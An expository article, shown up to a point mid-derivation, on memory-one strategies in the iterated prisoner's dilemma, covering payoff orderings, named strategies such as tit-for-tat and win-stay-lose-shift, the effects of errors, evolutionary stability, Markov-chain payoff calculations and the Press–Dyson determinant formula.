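# Memory-one strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma: four cooperation probabilities, strategy grids and evolutionary cycles

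## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and evolution in a population

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the repeated (or iterated) prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play many rounds and can react to earlier ones. Biologists and social scientists use it as the standard model of direct reciprocity, in which a player benefits from cooperating because the same partner may cooperate in return later. Much of the theory concerns memory-one strategies, which set a player's chance of cooperating based only on the outcome of the previous round.

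The game goes back to 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the Rand Corporation, persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists to follow. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting.

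### A single round

Both players choose at the same time, so neither can react to the other's choice. Game theorists label the four possible payoffs T, R, P and S, and two sets of values are common. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used 5, 3, 1 and 0 in his computer tournaments of the 1980s. The other set comes from the donation game, which LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) study in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*. There, cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by c and raises the co-player's by b, with b greater than c.

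| Player's move | Co-player's move | Player's payoff | Axelrod's value | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Cooperate | T (temptation) | 5 | b |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | R (reward) | 3 | b − c |
| Defect | Defect | P (punishment) | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | S (sucker's payoff) | 0 | −c |

A game of this form is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. In a single round, this ordering means that a player earns more by defecting, whatever the co-player does. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the co-player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the co-player defects. The same is true for the co-player, so both defect and earn 1 each, when mutual cooperation would have given them 3 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

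Theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S for the repeated game. Without it, two players could do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. With Axelrod's payoffs, turn-taking averages 2.5 per round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation. In the donation game, turn-taking averages (b − c)/2, half the payoff from steady cooperation, so the condition always holds.

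In the donation game, cooperation costs c whatever the co-player does, but with Axelrod's payoffs it costs 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. LaPorte and colleagues point out that when the cost is constant (R + P = T + S), long-run payoffs depend only on how often each player cooperates, not on when. With Axelrod's payoffs, the timing matters too. A result for one version therefore may not carry over to the other, and there is some evidence that it often won't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Kretz from 2011 in which the ranking of short-memory strategies in round-robin tournaments changed with the payoff values.

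### Many rounds

In theory, repetition alone is not enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose two players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. No round follows round 100, so both defect, as they would in a single game. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people mostly ignore this argument until the last few rounds. The argument requires a last round that the players can foresee, so theorists assume either that another round follows each one with some probability w or that the game never ends.

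A player using the strategy ALLD always defects, and one using ALLC always cooperates. A player using tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move in every later round.

Against ALLD or ALLC, defection is still best in every round, because the co-player's behaviour will not change. Against TFT, however, a player who always cooperates earns 3 per round with Axelrod's payoffs, for an expected total of 3/(1 − w). A player who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Always cooperating therefore earns more than always defecting only when w exceeds 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, and always cooperating earns more than this only when w exceeds 2/3.

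As w approaches 1 the game becomes infinitely long. Total payoffs are then infinite and can't be compared, so theorists use the average payoff per round, which converges to a fixed value for all the strategies considered here. This idealisation represents relationships in which the players never have reason to think that a meeting is their last. Payoffs that occur only once do not affect the average, including the 5 that an ALLD player gets from a TFT player in the first round and the TFT player's 0.

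Axelrod's tournaments made TFT famous. He invited people to submit programs, each of which played every other. TFT won the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 63. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code of those 63 programs running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. TFT won about 63% of the replays, and a more elaborate relative of TFT by Otto Borufsen won about 31%, so with a different random seed Axelrod might have announced another winner. Knight and colleagues also found that the field of 63 was especially favourable to TFT. This fits TFT's result in a close copy of the tournament staged for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book, in which it finished fourteenth out of fifty.

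A strategy's tournament score therefore depends as much on the other entrants as on the strategy itself. Equilibrium analysis doesn't single out a best strategy either. TFT forms a Nash equilibrium with itself if the game is long enough, but so does ALLD. Repetition makes cooperation possible in equilibrium but doesn't guarantee it. A family of results called the folk theorem shows that, for any fraction between 0 and 1, some Nash equilibrium has the players cooperating with each other in exactly that fraction of rounds.

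### Slips of the hand

So far, every player has made the move they intended. Many models instead let each player make the opposite of the intended move with a small probability ε, the error rate. Economists call this the "trembling hand". Zhang, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas*, set ε at 0.1%, so a pair of players makes an error about once every 500 rounds.

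Such rare mistakes barely affect two ALLC players, but they do lasting damage to cooperation between two TFT players. If Ann and Bob both play TFT and Ann defects by accident after a run of mutual cooperation, Bob copies her defection in the next round while she copies his earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting, each earning an average of 2.5 per round, until one of them makes another mistake. Mutual cooperation returns if the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, but if the player due to cooperate defects, both keep defecting until yet another mistake sets them alternating again.

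In the long run the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes, so the average payoff is (R + S + T + P)/4, or 2.25 with Axelrod's values, the same as for two players tossing coins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this result holds for any error rate ε between 0 and 1/2. Rarer slips make each phase last longer but leave the shares of time unchanged. A TFT pair therefore averages 2.25 even if only one move in a million is a slip, compared with 3 if there are no errors.

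Errors also simplify the theory. They eventually lead any pair of players to every possible outcome, whatever their first moves, so in an infinitely long game the first move generally has no effect on the average payoff. A memory-one strategy then needs only four numbers, the probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round.

### From two players to a population

Evolutionary models of the game are used to study which strategies spread in a population. Each player has a fixed strategy, plays the repeated game with others and collects payoffs. Strategies that earn more become more common, either by inheritance, if payoffs stand for numbers of offspring, or by imitation, if players copy those who do well. The mathematics is much the same in both cases, and players don't have to be rational or understand the game. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*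 separates a short time scale, on which players play their rounds with fixed strategies, from a long one, on which they change strategies.

The simplest case is a population of only ALLC and ALLD players. Let x be the share of ALLC players. With Axelrod's payoffs, an ALLC player earns 3x on average and an ALLD player earns 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. The ALLD player earns 1 + x more, which is positive for every mix, so the share of ALLD grows until no ALLC players remain. Selection favours strategies that earn more than others, even when their spread makes everyone poorer. Here the average payoff in the population falls from 3 to 1.

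With more strategies it helps to start from a population that uses only one. That strategy is the resident, and a rare new strategy that appears in it is a mutant. While the mutant is rare its players meet almost nobody but residents, so what matters at the start is whether they earn more against residents than residents earn against each other. If they do, the mutant can spread, and it is said to invade. These are the long-run average payoffs, without errors, for the three strategies above:

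| Player's strategy | Against ALLC | Against ALLD | Against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| ALLD | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| TFT | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Each column shows how mutants fare in one resident population. An ALLD mutant earns 5 among ALLC residents, who earn 3, so it invades. Among TFT residents it earns only 1 and dies out. Three mutants only tie with the residents: TFT among ALLC, TFT among ALLD, and ALLC among TFT. A Nash equilibrium allows such ties because it requires only that nobody can gain by switching.

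John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced a stricter notion, evolutionary stability, in 1973. A resident strategy is evolutionarily stable if every possible mutant meets one of two conditions. Either the mutant earns less against the resident than the resident earns against itself, or these two payoffs are equal and the mutant earns less against itself than the resident earns against the mutant. Defection is evolutionarily stable in the one-round game, because a cooperating mutant earns 0 against defectors, who earn 1 against each other.

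The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives an example of an equilibrium that is not evolutionarily stable. Two players earn 2 each if both choose option A and 1 each otherwise. A population that always chooses B is in equilibrium, since a lone A player also earns 1. But if a second A player appears, the two earn 2 each when they meet, and A spreads. In the table, TFT can spread among ALLD players in the same way. One TFT player among ALLD residents does no worse than they do, and two TFT players do better.

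Errors break all three ties. At ε = 0.1%, a TFT player among ALLC residents gains about two thousandths of a point per round by answering their accidental defections. Among ALLD residents, a TFT player loses about a thousandth of a point per round by answering their accidental cooperation. Strictly speaking, ALLD is now stable against TFT, but in a population of 100, a second TFT player is enough to give each of the two a gain more than ten times as large as this loss. A resident TFT population is less stable. Its players earn 2.25 from one another, while an ALLC mutant earns nearly 3 from them, because a TFT player returns to cooperation as soon as the ALLC player does. ALLC could enter an error-free TFT population only by drift, but with errors selection favors it, and ALLD can then invade the ALLC population.

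Axelrod ran an evolutionary version of his tournament, and TFT was still growing fastest after a thousand generations. But he started with the 63 submitted programs and added no new ones, and the players made no errors. If mutants were allowed, the success of TFT would allow ALLC to spread, and ALLC would then allow ALLD to spread. Such a succession may never stop. Rock-scissors-paper, for instance, has no evolutionarily stable strategy. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak 2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that cooperation is "never fully stable" and that populations often cycle between cooperation and defection, but it also describes conditions under which large populations stay cooperative.

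ALLC, ALLD and TFT are only three of the infinitely many memory-one strategies. Zhang and colleagues set 1,296 of them against each other, with each a possible mutant in a population of any other. They then repeated the contest with one added strategy that uses more than the previous round. The two contests test what happens when so many simple strategies compete, and whether a single new one can determine the outcome.

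## Describing a strategy by four cooperation probabilities

The vector (p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD) describes a memory-one strategy by giving the player's probability of cooperating after each outcome of the previous round. The first letter is the player's own last move and the second is the co-player's. If Ann cooperated and Bob defected, Ann cooperates next with her p_CD and Bob with his p_DC. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, note that this convention gives a vector the same meaning whichever player uses it.

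Each of the four probabilities lies between 0 and 1, so every memory-one strategy is a point in the four-dimensional cube [0,1]⁴. Players whose strategies are close together in the cube cooperate with nearly the same probability after any given round.

Papers differ in how they label and order the entries. Hauert and Stenull (2002), in *Simple Adaptive Strategy Wins the Prisoner's Dilemma*, label the entries by the player's last payoff, as (p_R, p_S, p_T, p_P). This is the same order, because a player who cooperated with a defector has just earned S. The order of the two middle entries is worth checking, because swapping them turns TFT, (1,0,1,0), into (1,1,0,0), a player who repeats their own last move whatever the co-player does. ALLC and ALLD look the same either way, so a mix-up is easy to miss.

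### The opening move

The four entries don't cover the first round, which has no previous outcome, so a complete description needs a fifth number, p_0, the probability of cooperating in that round. Hilbe and colleagues put p_0 last, after a semicolon. In this notation, TFT is (1,0,1,0;1), and a "suspicious" version that opens with defection is (1,0,1,0;0). *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* puts p_0 first.

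Without errors, the first moves can determine the rest of the game. Two players with the vector (1,0,1,0) cooperate forever if both open with cooperation, and defect forever if both open with defection. If only one of them cooperates at the start, they take turns exploiting each other. With Axelrod's payoffs, each player averages 3, 1 and 2.5 points per round in these three cases, respectively. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, study games without errors and so have to specify the first moves in such cases.

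Errors remove this dependence on the opening move in an infinitely long game. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, point out that each pair of strategies then has exactly one long-run division of time among the four outcomes. The opening still matters in the short run, which can last many rounds for some pairs. At ε = 0.1%, two TFT players have a 90% chance of playing 50 rounds without an error, so p_0 largely determines the course of such a game. Leaving out p_0 is safe only if the game lasts much longer than the usual wait for an error.

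### Some named strategies

| Strategy | Vector | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD | (0, 0, 0, 0) | Always defect |
| ALLC | (1, 1, 1, 1) | Always cooperate |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | Copy the co-player's last move |
| Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) | (1, x, 1, x), with x between 0 and 1 | Return cooperation, and forgive a defection with probability x |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | Cooperate only if both players made the same move |
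| GRIM | (1, 0, 0, 0) | Cooperate only after mutual cooperation |
| Firm-but-fair | (1, 0, 1, 2/3) | Play TFT, but after mutual defection cooperate two times in three |
| Random player | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | Toss a coin every round |

The generosity x in GTFT has an upper limit. In the donation game, a steady defector receives b from a GTFT player in a share x of the rounds, for an average of xb per round, while a steady cooperator averages b − c. Steady defection therefore does no better than steady cooperation as long as x is at most 1 − c/b, and Baek and colleagues define GTFT by setting x to this maximum. If b is 3 and c is 1, a GTFT player forgives two defections in three on average.

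WSLS, also called Pavlov, gets its name from treating R and T as wins and S and P as losses. After a win the player repeats the last move, and after a loss switches. Two WSLS players recover quickly from a mistake. If one defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then both return to cooperation. A WSLS player also exploits an ALLC player, because after an accidental defection it earns T and keeps defecting.

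GRIM differs from WSLS only in the last entry, but that entry determines what happens after a slip. Two GRIM players who have fallen into mutual defection resume cooperation only if both slip in the same round, which has probability ε². At ε = 0.1%, they cooperate for about 500 rounds and then defect for about a million. Two WSLS players cooperate almost all the time when errors are rare, so Baek and colleagues call WSLS a self-cooperator, whereas GRIM is a self-defector.

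### Corners and slices of the cube

The cube's 16 corners, where every entry is 0 or 1, are the deterministic (or pure) strategies. They include ALLD, ALLC, TFT, WSLS and GRIM. At every other point, the player randomises after at least one outcome. The random player is at the centre.

A reactive player responds only to the co-player's last move, so p_CC = p_DC and p_CD = p_DD. Two numbers are therefore enough to describe a reactive strategy, and these strategies form a flat square inside the cube. Its corners are ALLD, ALLC, TFT and anti-tit-for-tat, (0,1,0,1), which plays the opposite of the co-player's last move. GTFT lies on the edge between TFT and ALLC. An unconditional player ignores both players' last moves, so all four probabilities are equal. The unconditional strategies form the diagonal of the square that runs from ALLD through the random player to ALLC. Nowak also calls the unconditional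 strategies memory-0 and the reactive ones memory-1/2.

Strategies that respond only to the player's own last move, with p_CC = p_CD and p_DC = p_DD, form a second square. These "self-reactive" strategies simplify the search for good replies. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) shows that some deterministic self-reactive strategy is always a best reply to a reactive one. The deterministic strategies are the square's four corners: ALLC, ALLD, alternating and repeating one's own last move. A player who always repeats their own move either always cooperates or always defects, so finding the best reply to TFT only requires comparing steady cooperation, steady defection and alternation. In the donation game, as Lesigang and colleagues point out, alternation can be left out as well.

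LaPorte and colleagues focus on a larger, three-dimensional set of strategies, those with p_CD = p_DC. They call these counting strategies because the player responds only to how many of the two players cooperated. WSLS, GRIM, ALLC and ALLD are counting strategies, but TFT is not. If a population starts in this set and evolves by very small steps towards higher payoffs, it never leaves the set.

The unconditional strategies are all reactive, and the reactive ones are all memory-one, so a player who can use the whole cube has every option a more restricted player has, but this does not guarantee a higher payoff. Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022), in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, simulated pairs of players who repeatedly tried random new strategies and tended to keep those that gave higher payoffs. One player could choose from the whole cube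 and the other only from the reactive square. In a donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.2, the reactive player averaged 0.40 and the memory-one player 0.38. Two reactive players also averaged 0.38 each, so access to the whole cube did not raise a player's average when the other player was limited to reactive strategies. When both players had access to it, they averaged 0.48 each.

### How errors shrink the cube

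If errors flip each intended move with probability ε, a player who intends to cooperate with probability p actually cooperates with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). The first term covers intended cooperation that succeeds, and the second covers intended defection that becomes cooperation by mistake. The formula simplifies to ε + (1 − 2ε)p. It applies separately to each of the four cooperation probabilities and moves them towards 1/2.

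At ε = 0.01, an entry of 1 becomes 0.99, an entry of 0 becomes 0.01, and an entry of 1/2 stays the same. ALLC becomes (0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99), the form it takes in Hauert and Stenull's simulations, and TFT becomes (0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01). The cube shrinks around its centre to a side length of 0.98. Equal entries stay equal, so reactive strategies remain reactive and unconditional ones remain unconditional. If ε were 1/2, the cube would collapse to a point and every player would cooperate with probability 1/2.

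The smaller cube keeps 92% of the original volume but loses the entire surface, where many of the important strategies lie. Nowak reports that LaPorte and colleagues followed evolution in small steps from 6,561 starting points in a donation game with c/b = 0.1, and that all but 387 of the paths ended on the surface. Nowak's own simulations build in noise differently, by drawing each entry directly from the range between ε and 1 − ε, with ε = 0.0001. The available strategies are the same as with errors, but an entry of 0.3 stays at exactly 0.3.

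### Partner and competitive strategies

Hilbe and colleagues identified two regions of the cube where a strategy guarantees a relation between the players' payoffs whatever the co-player does, even if the co-player has a longer memory. The first region contains partner strategies. A player using one is never the first to defect, and whenever this player averages less than R, so does the co-player. The co-player therefore can't gain by refusing to cooperate, so every partner strategy is a Nash equilibrium with itself. The second region contains competitive strategies, whose user always earns at least as much as the co-player.

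Never defecting first requires p_0 = p_CC = 1, so all partner strategies lie on a single face of the cube. This face is an ordinary three-dimensional cube with the other three entries as its axes. Hilbe and colleagues prove that testing a strategy there against just two co-players is enough. The first always defects. The second opens with defection and then plays (0,1,1,1), which means defecting after mutual cooperation and otherwise cooperating until it returns. A strategy is a partner strategy if both of these co-players average less than R. In an infinitely long game, this gives two conditions:

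(T − R) p_DD < (R − P)(1 − p_CD)

(T − R) p_DC < (R − S)(1 − p_CD)

The first condition compares a steady defector's gains, in rounds when the other player cooperates, with its losses from mutual defection in the remaining rounds. The second makes the same comparison for a co-player who defects and then cooperates.

With Axelrod's payoffs, the conditions become p_CD + p_DD < 1 and p_DC < 1.5(1 − p_CD), and partner strategies fill about 43% of the face. TFT and GRIM qualify, and so does GTFT if x is below 1/3. ALLC fails because it never punishes defection. WSLS narrowly fails because a steady defector earns 5 and 1 in turn against it, an average of exactly 3, the same as from cooperating. But in the donation game, WSLS is a partner strategy whenever b is more than 2c.

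The region gets smaller if the game may end. When the chance w of another round is 2/3, partner strategies fill only about 9% of the face, and at 1/2 none are left. As w falls, GRIM is the last strategy to remain a partner, because no strategy punishes defection more harshly. TFT is a partner only when w is above 2/3, which is also when steady cooperation with a TFT player gives a higher payoff than alternating between cooperation and defection.

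Competitive strategies lie on the face p_DD = 0, because a player who sometimes cooperated after mutual defection would fall behind a steady defector. In an infinitely long game the only other condition is p_CD + p_DC ≤ 1, which half of the face satisfies. ALLD, TFT and GRIM all meet both conditions. TFT and GRIM are also partner strategies, but this overlap disappears if the game may end, because a partner has to open with cooperation and a competitive player with defection.

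According to Hilbe and colleagues' summary of earlier research, partner strategies do well in evolving populations and competitive ones do poorly. But their definitions assume that players carry out their moves correctly, and being in the partner region is a poor guide to how well a strategy copes with errors. With Axelrod's payoffs, TFT and GRIM are in the region and WSLS is just outside it. Yet when players make rare errors, two WSLS players average nearly 3, while two TFT players average 2.25 and two GRIM players barely more than 1.

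### What one round of memory leaves out

Baek and colleagues cite experiments in which simple rules based on the last round describe most people's play well, although the share of past cooperation also has some influence. Such rules can retain some information from earlier rounds. For example, a GRIM player keeps defecting long after the first betrayal because the player defects after any round in which they defected.

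Four probabilities cannot, however, describe a strategy that counts earlier moves. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, defects only after the co-player has defected twice in a row. If the player cooperated in the last round and the co-player defected, the right response depends on whether this was the first defection or the second, but a memory-one player has only one entry, p_CD, for both cases. Setting p_CD to 1/2 would make the player about as patient on average, but it would sometimes leave exploitation unpunished and would sometimes start a cycle of retaliation over a single accidental defection. For the same reason, a memory-one player cannot distinguish a defection after a thousand rounds of cooperation from the latest of many.

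Some strategies avoid this limit by keeping a running record. Hauert and Stenull's Adaptor adds one of four fixed amounts to a running total after each round, depending on the payoff, and its user cooperates as long as the total stays between −1 and 1. In Zhang and colleagues' adaptive coordination (ADCO), a player counts consecutive rounds in which both players made the same move and, after enough of them, tolerates a single mismatch.

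The more common extension is the memory-n strategy, which sets a probability of cooperating for every possible history of the last n rounds. Each round has four possible outcomes, so the strategy is a vector of 4ⁿ probabilities, and there are 2^(4ⁿ) deterministic strategies.

| Rounds remembered | Entries in the vector | Deterministic strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

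The order of the entries needs even more care here, because Zhang and colleagues write the oldest round first, while *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) starts with the most recent. The same string of letters can therefore stand for histories with the rounds in reverse order. One way to limit the number of entries is to consider only the co-player's last n moves, which leaves 2ⁿ. Tit-for-two-tats then needs four numbers again, one for each combination of the co-player's last two moves.

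Researchers have disagreed about how much the extra memory adds. Hauert and Stenull wrote in 2002 that longer vectors had not revealed substantially new patterns of play. In Nowak's 2026 simulations of large populations, the 65,536 deterministic memory-two strategies led to the maximum payoff in every social dilemma tested, while the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies mostly did not. When players could also use strategies whose probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1, memory-one strategies were enough to reach the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma.

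## Calculating the long-run payoffs of two memory-one strategies

Two memory-one strategies together determine the probability of moving from any outcome in one round to any outcome in the next. A short calculation with these probabilities gives the share of rounds that the pair spends in each outcome, and therefore the average payoffs. The 1,296 strategies in Zhang and colleagues' experiment form 840,456 pairs, including each strategy paired with itself. Simulating that many long games would be slow and would give only approximate payoffs.

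### From two vectors to a transition matrix

Suppose Ann plays with the vector p and Bob with the vector q. After each round the game is in one of four states, CC, CD, DC or DD, with Ann's move written first. Each player's probability of cooperating in the next round depends only on this state, so the state also determines the probabilities of the next state. The sequence of states is therefore a Markov chain, a process whose future depends only on its present state.

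Ann's CD is Bob's DC, and the reverse, so Bob uses q_DC after CD and q_CD after DC. In Ann's order of the states, his probabilities are (q_CC, q_DC, q_CD, q_DD), which Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, calls Bob's response vector. If Bob plays TFT, his strategy vector is (1,0,1,0), but his response vector is (1,1,0,0), because he cooperates whenever Ann has just cooperated.

Let a be Ann's chance of cooperating in the next round and b Bob's. Both depend on the current state:

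| Current state | Ann's chance a | Bob's chance b |
|---|---|---|
| CC | p_CC | q_CC |
| CD | p_CD | q_DC |
| DC | p_DC | q_CD |
| DD | p_DD | q_DD |

The players choose independently, so the chance of each next state is a product of two probabilities. The next state is CC with probability ab, CD with a(1 − b), DC with (1 − a)b, and DD with (1 − a)(1 − b). After CD, for example, both cooperate with probability p_CD q_DC. These products form the 4 × 4 transition matrix M, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state.

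Each row sums to 1, since one of the four states has to come next. If players make errors, the entries of p and q are the cooperation probabilities with those errors included.

### The stationary distribution and the payoffs

Let v(n) be the row of four probabilities for the outcome of round n. Multiplying it by the matrix gives the probabilities for the next round, v(n + 1) = v(n)M. A distribution that stays the same under this step is stationary:

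v = vM

For each state, this equation requires the share of rounds spent there to equal the flow into it from all four states. The fourth of these equations follows from the other three, so the condition that the shares sum to 1 completes the system. Ann's and Bob's average payoffs are then

Ann: v · (R, S, T, P) = R v_CC + S v_CD + T v_DC + P v_DD

Bob: v · (R, T, S, P) = R v_CC + T v_CD + S v_DC + P v_DD

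S and T change places for Bob because he earns T in the rounds in which Ann earns S.

If all eight probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, as they do when players make errors, any state can follow any other and there is only one stationary distribution. If some are exactly 0 or 1, the game may have several sets of states that it can enter but never leave. Akin explains that each set then has its own stationary distribution, and the long-run distribution is their average, weighted by the chance that the game ends up in each set.

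If the game continues after each round only with probability w, the first round always matters. Hilbe and colleagues give the formula v = (1 − w) v(0) (I − wM)⁻¹, where v(0) is the distribution of outcomes in the opening round and I is the identity matrix. The payoffs follow from v as before. The method also works for longer memories. Nowak uses a chain with 4ⁿ states for memory-n strategies, so two memory-two players need a 16 × 16 matrix.

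### TFT against itself

With errors, TFT becomes (1 − ε, ε, 1 − ε, ε). If both players use it, the matrix is:

| From / to | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | ε² |
| CD | ε(1 − ε) | ε² | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) |
| DC | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² | ε² | ε(1 − ε) |
| DD | ε² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² |

The large entries, (1 − ε)², are the probabilities that neither player slips in a round. In that case, CC leads to CC, DD leads to DD, and CD and DC lead to each other.

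The columns of this matrix sum to 1, as the rows do. For example, the first column sums to (1 − ε)² + 2ε(1 − ε) + ε² = ((1 − ε) + ε)² = 1. If the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in each state, the flow into any state is a quarter of its column sum, which is 1/4, so v = (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) is stationary. For ε strictly between 0 and 1, every entry of the matrix is positive, so this stationary distribution is unique. Each player therefore averages (R + S + T + P)/4, or 2.25 with Axelrod's payoffs.

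At ε = 0 the equal shares are still stationary, but so are many other distributions. CC alone, DD alone, and CD together with DC each form a set of states that the game can't leave, and the opening moves decide which set the pair stays in. Any error rate above zero lets play move among all three, so even very rare errors change the long-run average.

When errors are rare, however, the pair takes many rounds to approach the average of 2.25. If one TFT player cooperates with probability x in this round, the other cooperates with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)x in the next, so the distance from 1/2 shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε per round. At ε = 0.1%, two TFT players who open with cooperation each still have a 91% chance of cooperating 100 rounds later, and a 57% chance after 1,000 rounds. TFT's average payoff is therefore much lower in a model that assumes infinitely many rounds than in a tournament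 with a few hundred.

### A steady defector against (1,0,0,p)

Now let Ann use (1,0,0,p) and Bob ALLD, without errors. This family runs from GRIM at p = 0 to WSLS at p = 1. Bob never cooperates, so after the first round only CD and DD can occur. From CD, Ann always moves to defection, so DD follows. From DD she cooperates with probability p, which leads to CD, and otherwise the pair stays in DD. The flow into CD must equal the share of rounds spent there:

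v_CD = p v_DD

As v_CD and v_DD sum to 1, v_DD is 1/(1 + p) and v_CD is p/(1 + p), which is also the share of rounds in which Ann cooperates. Bob averages (pT + P)/(1 + p) and Ann averages (pS + P)/(1 + p). Bob does worse than he would under steady mutual cooperation if

pT + P < (1 + p)R, or equivalently p < (R − P)/(T − R)

The numerator is what Bob loses in a round of mutual defection, and the denominator is what he gains by exploiting Ann for a round, both compared with a round of mutual cooperation. In the donation game the bound is b/c − 1. With Axelrod's payoffs it is (3 − 1)/(5 − 3) = 1.

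| p | Share of rounds in which Ann cooperates with ALLD | ALLD's payoff | Ann's payoff | Average loss per player from one slip between two players of Ann's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (GRIM) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Unlimited |
| 0.3 | 0.231 | 1.92 | 0.77 | 25.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.375 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 6.7 |
| 1 (WSLS) | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

WSLS is therefore exactly at the bound, while (1,0,0,0.6), which leads in one of the grids described later, holds ALLD to 2.5, half a point below the reward for cooperating. But two players of this kind lose points when one makes an error. Both then defect, and they return to mutual cooperation only when both cooperate in the same round, which has probability p² in each round that follows mutual defection. The last column gives the total points lost before cooperation resumes, compared with 3 per round, if no further error occurs. A smaller p deters defectors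 more strongly but increases this loss.

Errors also break the tie between WSLS and ALLD. With Axelrod's payoffs, an ALLD player among WSLS players averages 3 − 1.5ε, because it loses only when it cooperates by accident. Two WSLS players average about 3 − 5ε, since each error leads to a round of mutual defection. At ε = 0.1% the payoffs are 2.9985 for ALLD and about 2.995 for WSLS, so ALLD has a tiny advantage. In a donation game with b more than 2c there is no tie, and rare errors don't change which strategy does better.

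McAvoy and Nowak (2019), in *Reactive learning strategies for iterated games*, give the payoffs for ALLD against any memory-one strategy. The share of rounds in CD is p_DD/(1 − p_CD + p_DD), which depends on p_CD because a player may cooperate with a defector several times in a row. ALLD earns less than R if (T − R) p_DD < (R − P)(1 − p_CD), which is the first of the two conditions for a partner strategy. If the game may end, the opening round adds to the defector's profit and the bound gets tighter. For a player who opens with cooperation and continues with (1,0,0,p), Hilbe and colleagues' formula gives p < 2 − 1/w with Axelrod's payoffs, where w is the chance of another round. At p = 0.6, w must be above 5/7, or about 71%.

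### The determinant formula

Solving v = vM by hand is tedious when all four states occur. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a compact formula for the long-run payoffs. The formula also revealed a way to control payoffs that few had noticed.

They began by rewriting v = vM as v(M − I) = 0. The matrix M − I has determinant zero, and a standard rule of linear algebra (Cramer's rule) then gives the four entries of v, up to a common factor, as determinants of 3 × 3 blocks of M − I. For any list of four numbers f = (f₁, f₂, f₃, f₄), these blocks combine into one 4 × 4 determinant that is proportional to v · f. Adding the first column to the second and third leaves the determinant unchanged and simplifies it. Press and Dyson write the result as D(p, q, f), the determinant of these four columns:

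| Both players | Ann alone | Bob alone | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_CC q_CC − 1 | p_CC − 1 | q_CC − 1 | f₁ |
| p_CD q_DC | p_CD − 1 | q_DC | f₂ |
| p_DC q_CD | p_DC | q_CD − 1 | f₃ |
| p_DD q_DD | p_DD | q_DD | f₄ |

Ann's payoff is D with f = (R,S,T,P) divided by D with f = (1,1,1,1), which cancels the common factor. Bob's payoff is the same ratio with S and T swapped in the numerator.

*Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) gives a player's payoff against a fixed memory-one opponent as a ratio of two quadratic expressions in the player's own four probabilities. Such a ratio can have several local peaks, so a player who improves the payoff in small steps may stop at a strategy that is better than its neighbours but worse than a distant one.

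### Zero-determinant strategies

The second column of the determinant contains only Ann's probabilities. A determinant is zero if two of its columns are equal, so Ann can make it vanish by matching her column to f. Suppose she chooses p so that

(p_CC − 1, p_CD − 1, p_DC, p_DD) = α(R,S,T,P) + β(R,T,S,P) + γ(1,1,1,1)

for some constants α, β and γ that are not all zero. With the right-hand side as f, the determinant is zero whatever Bob does, and so

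α × (Ann's payoff) + β × (Bob's payoff) + γ = 0

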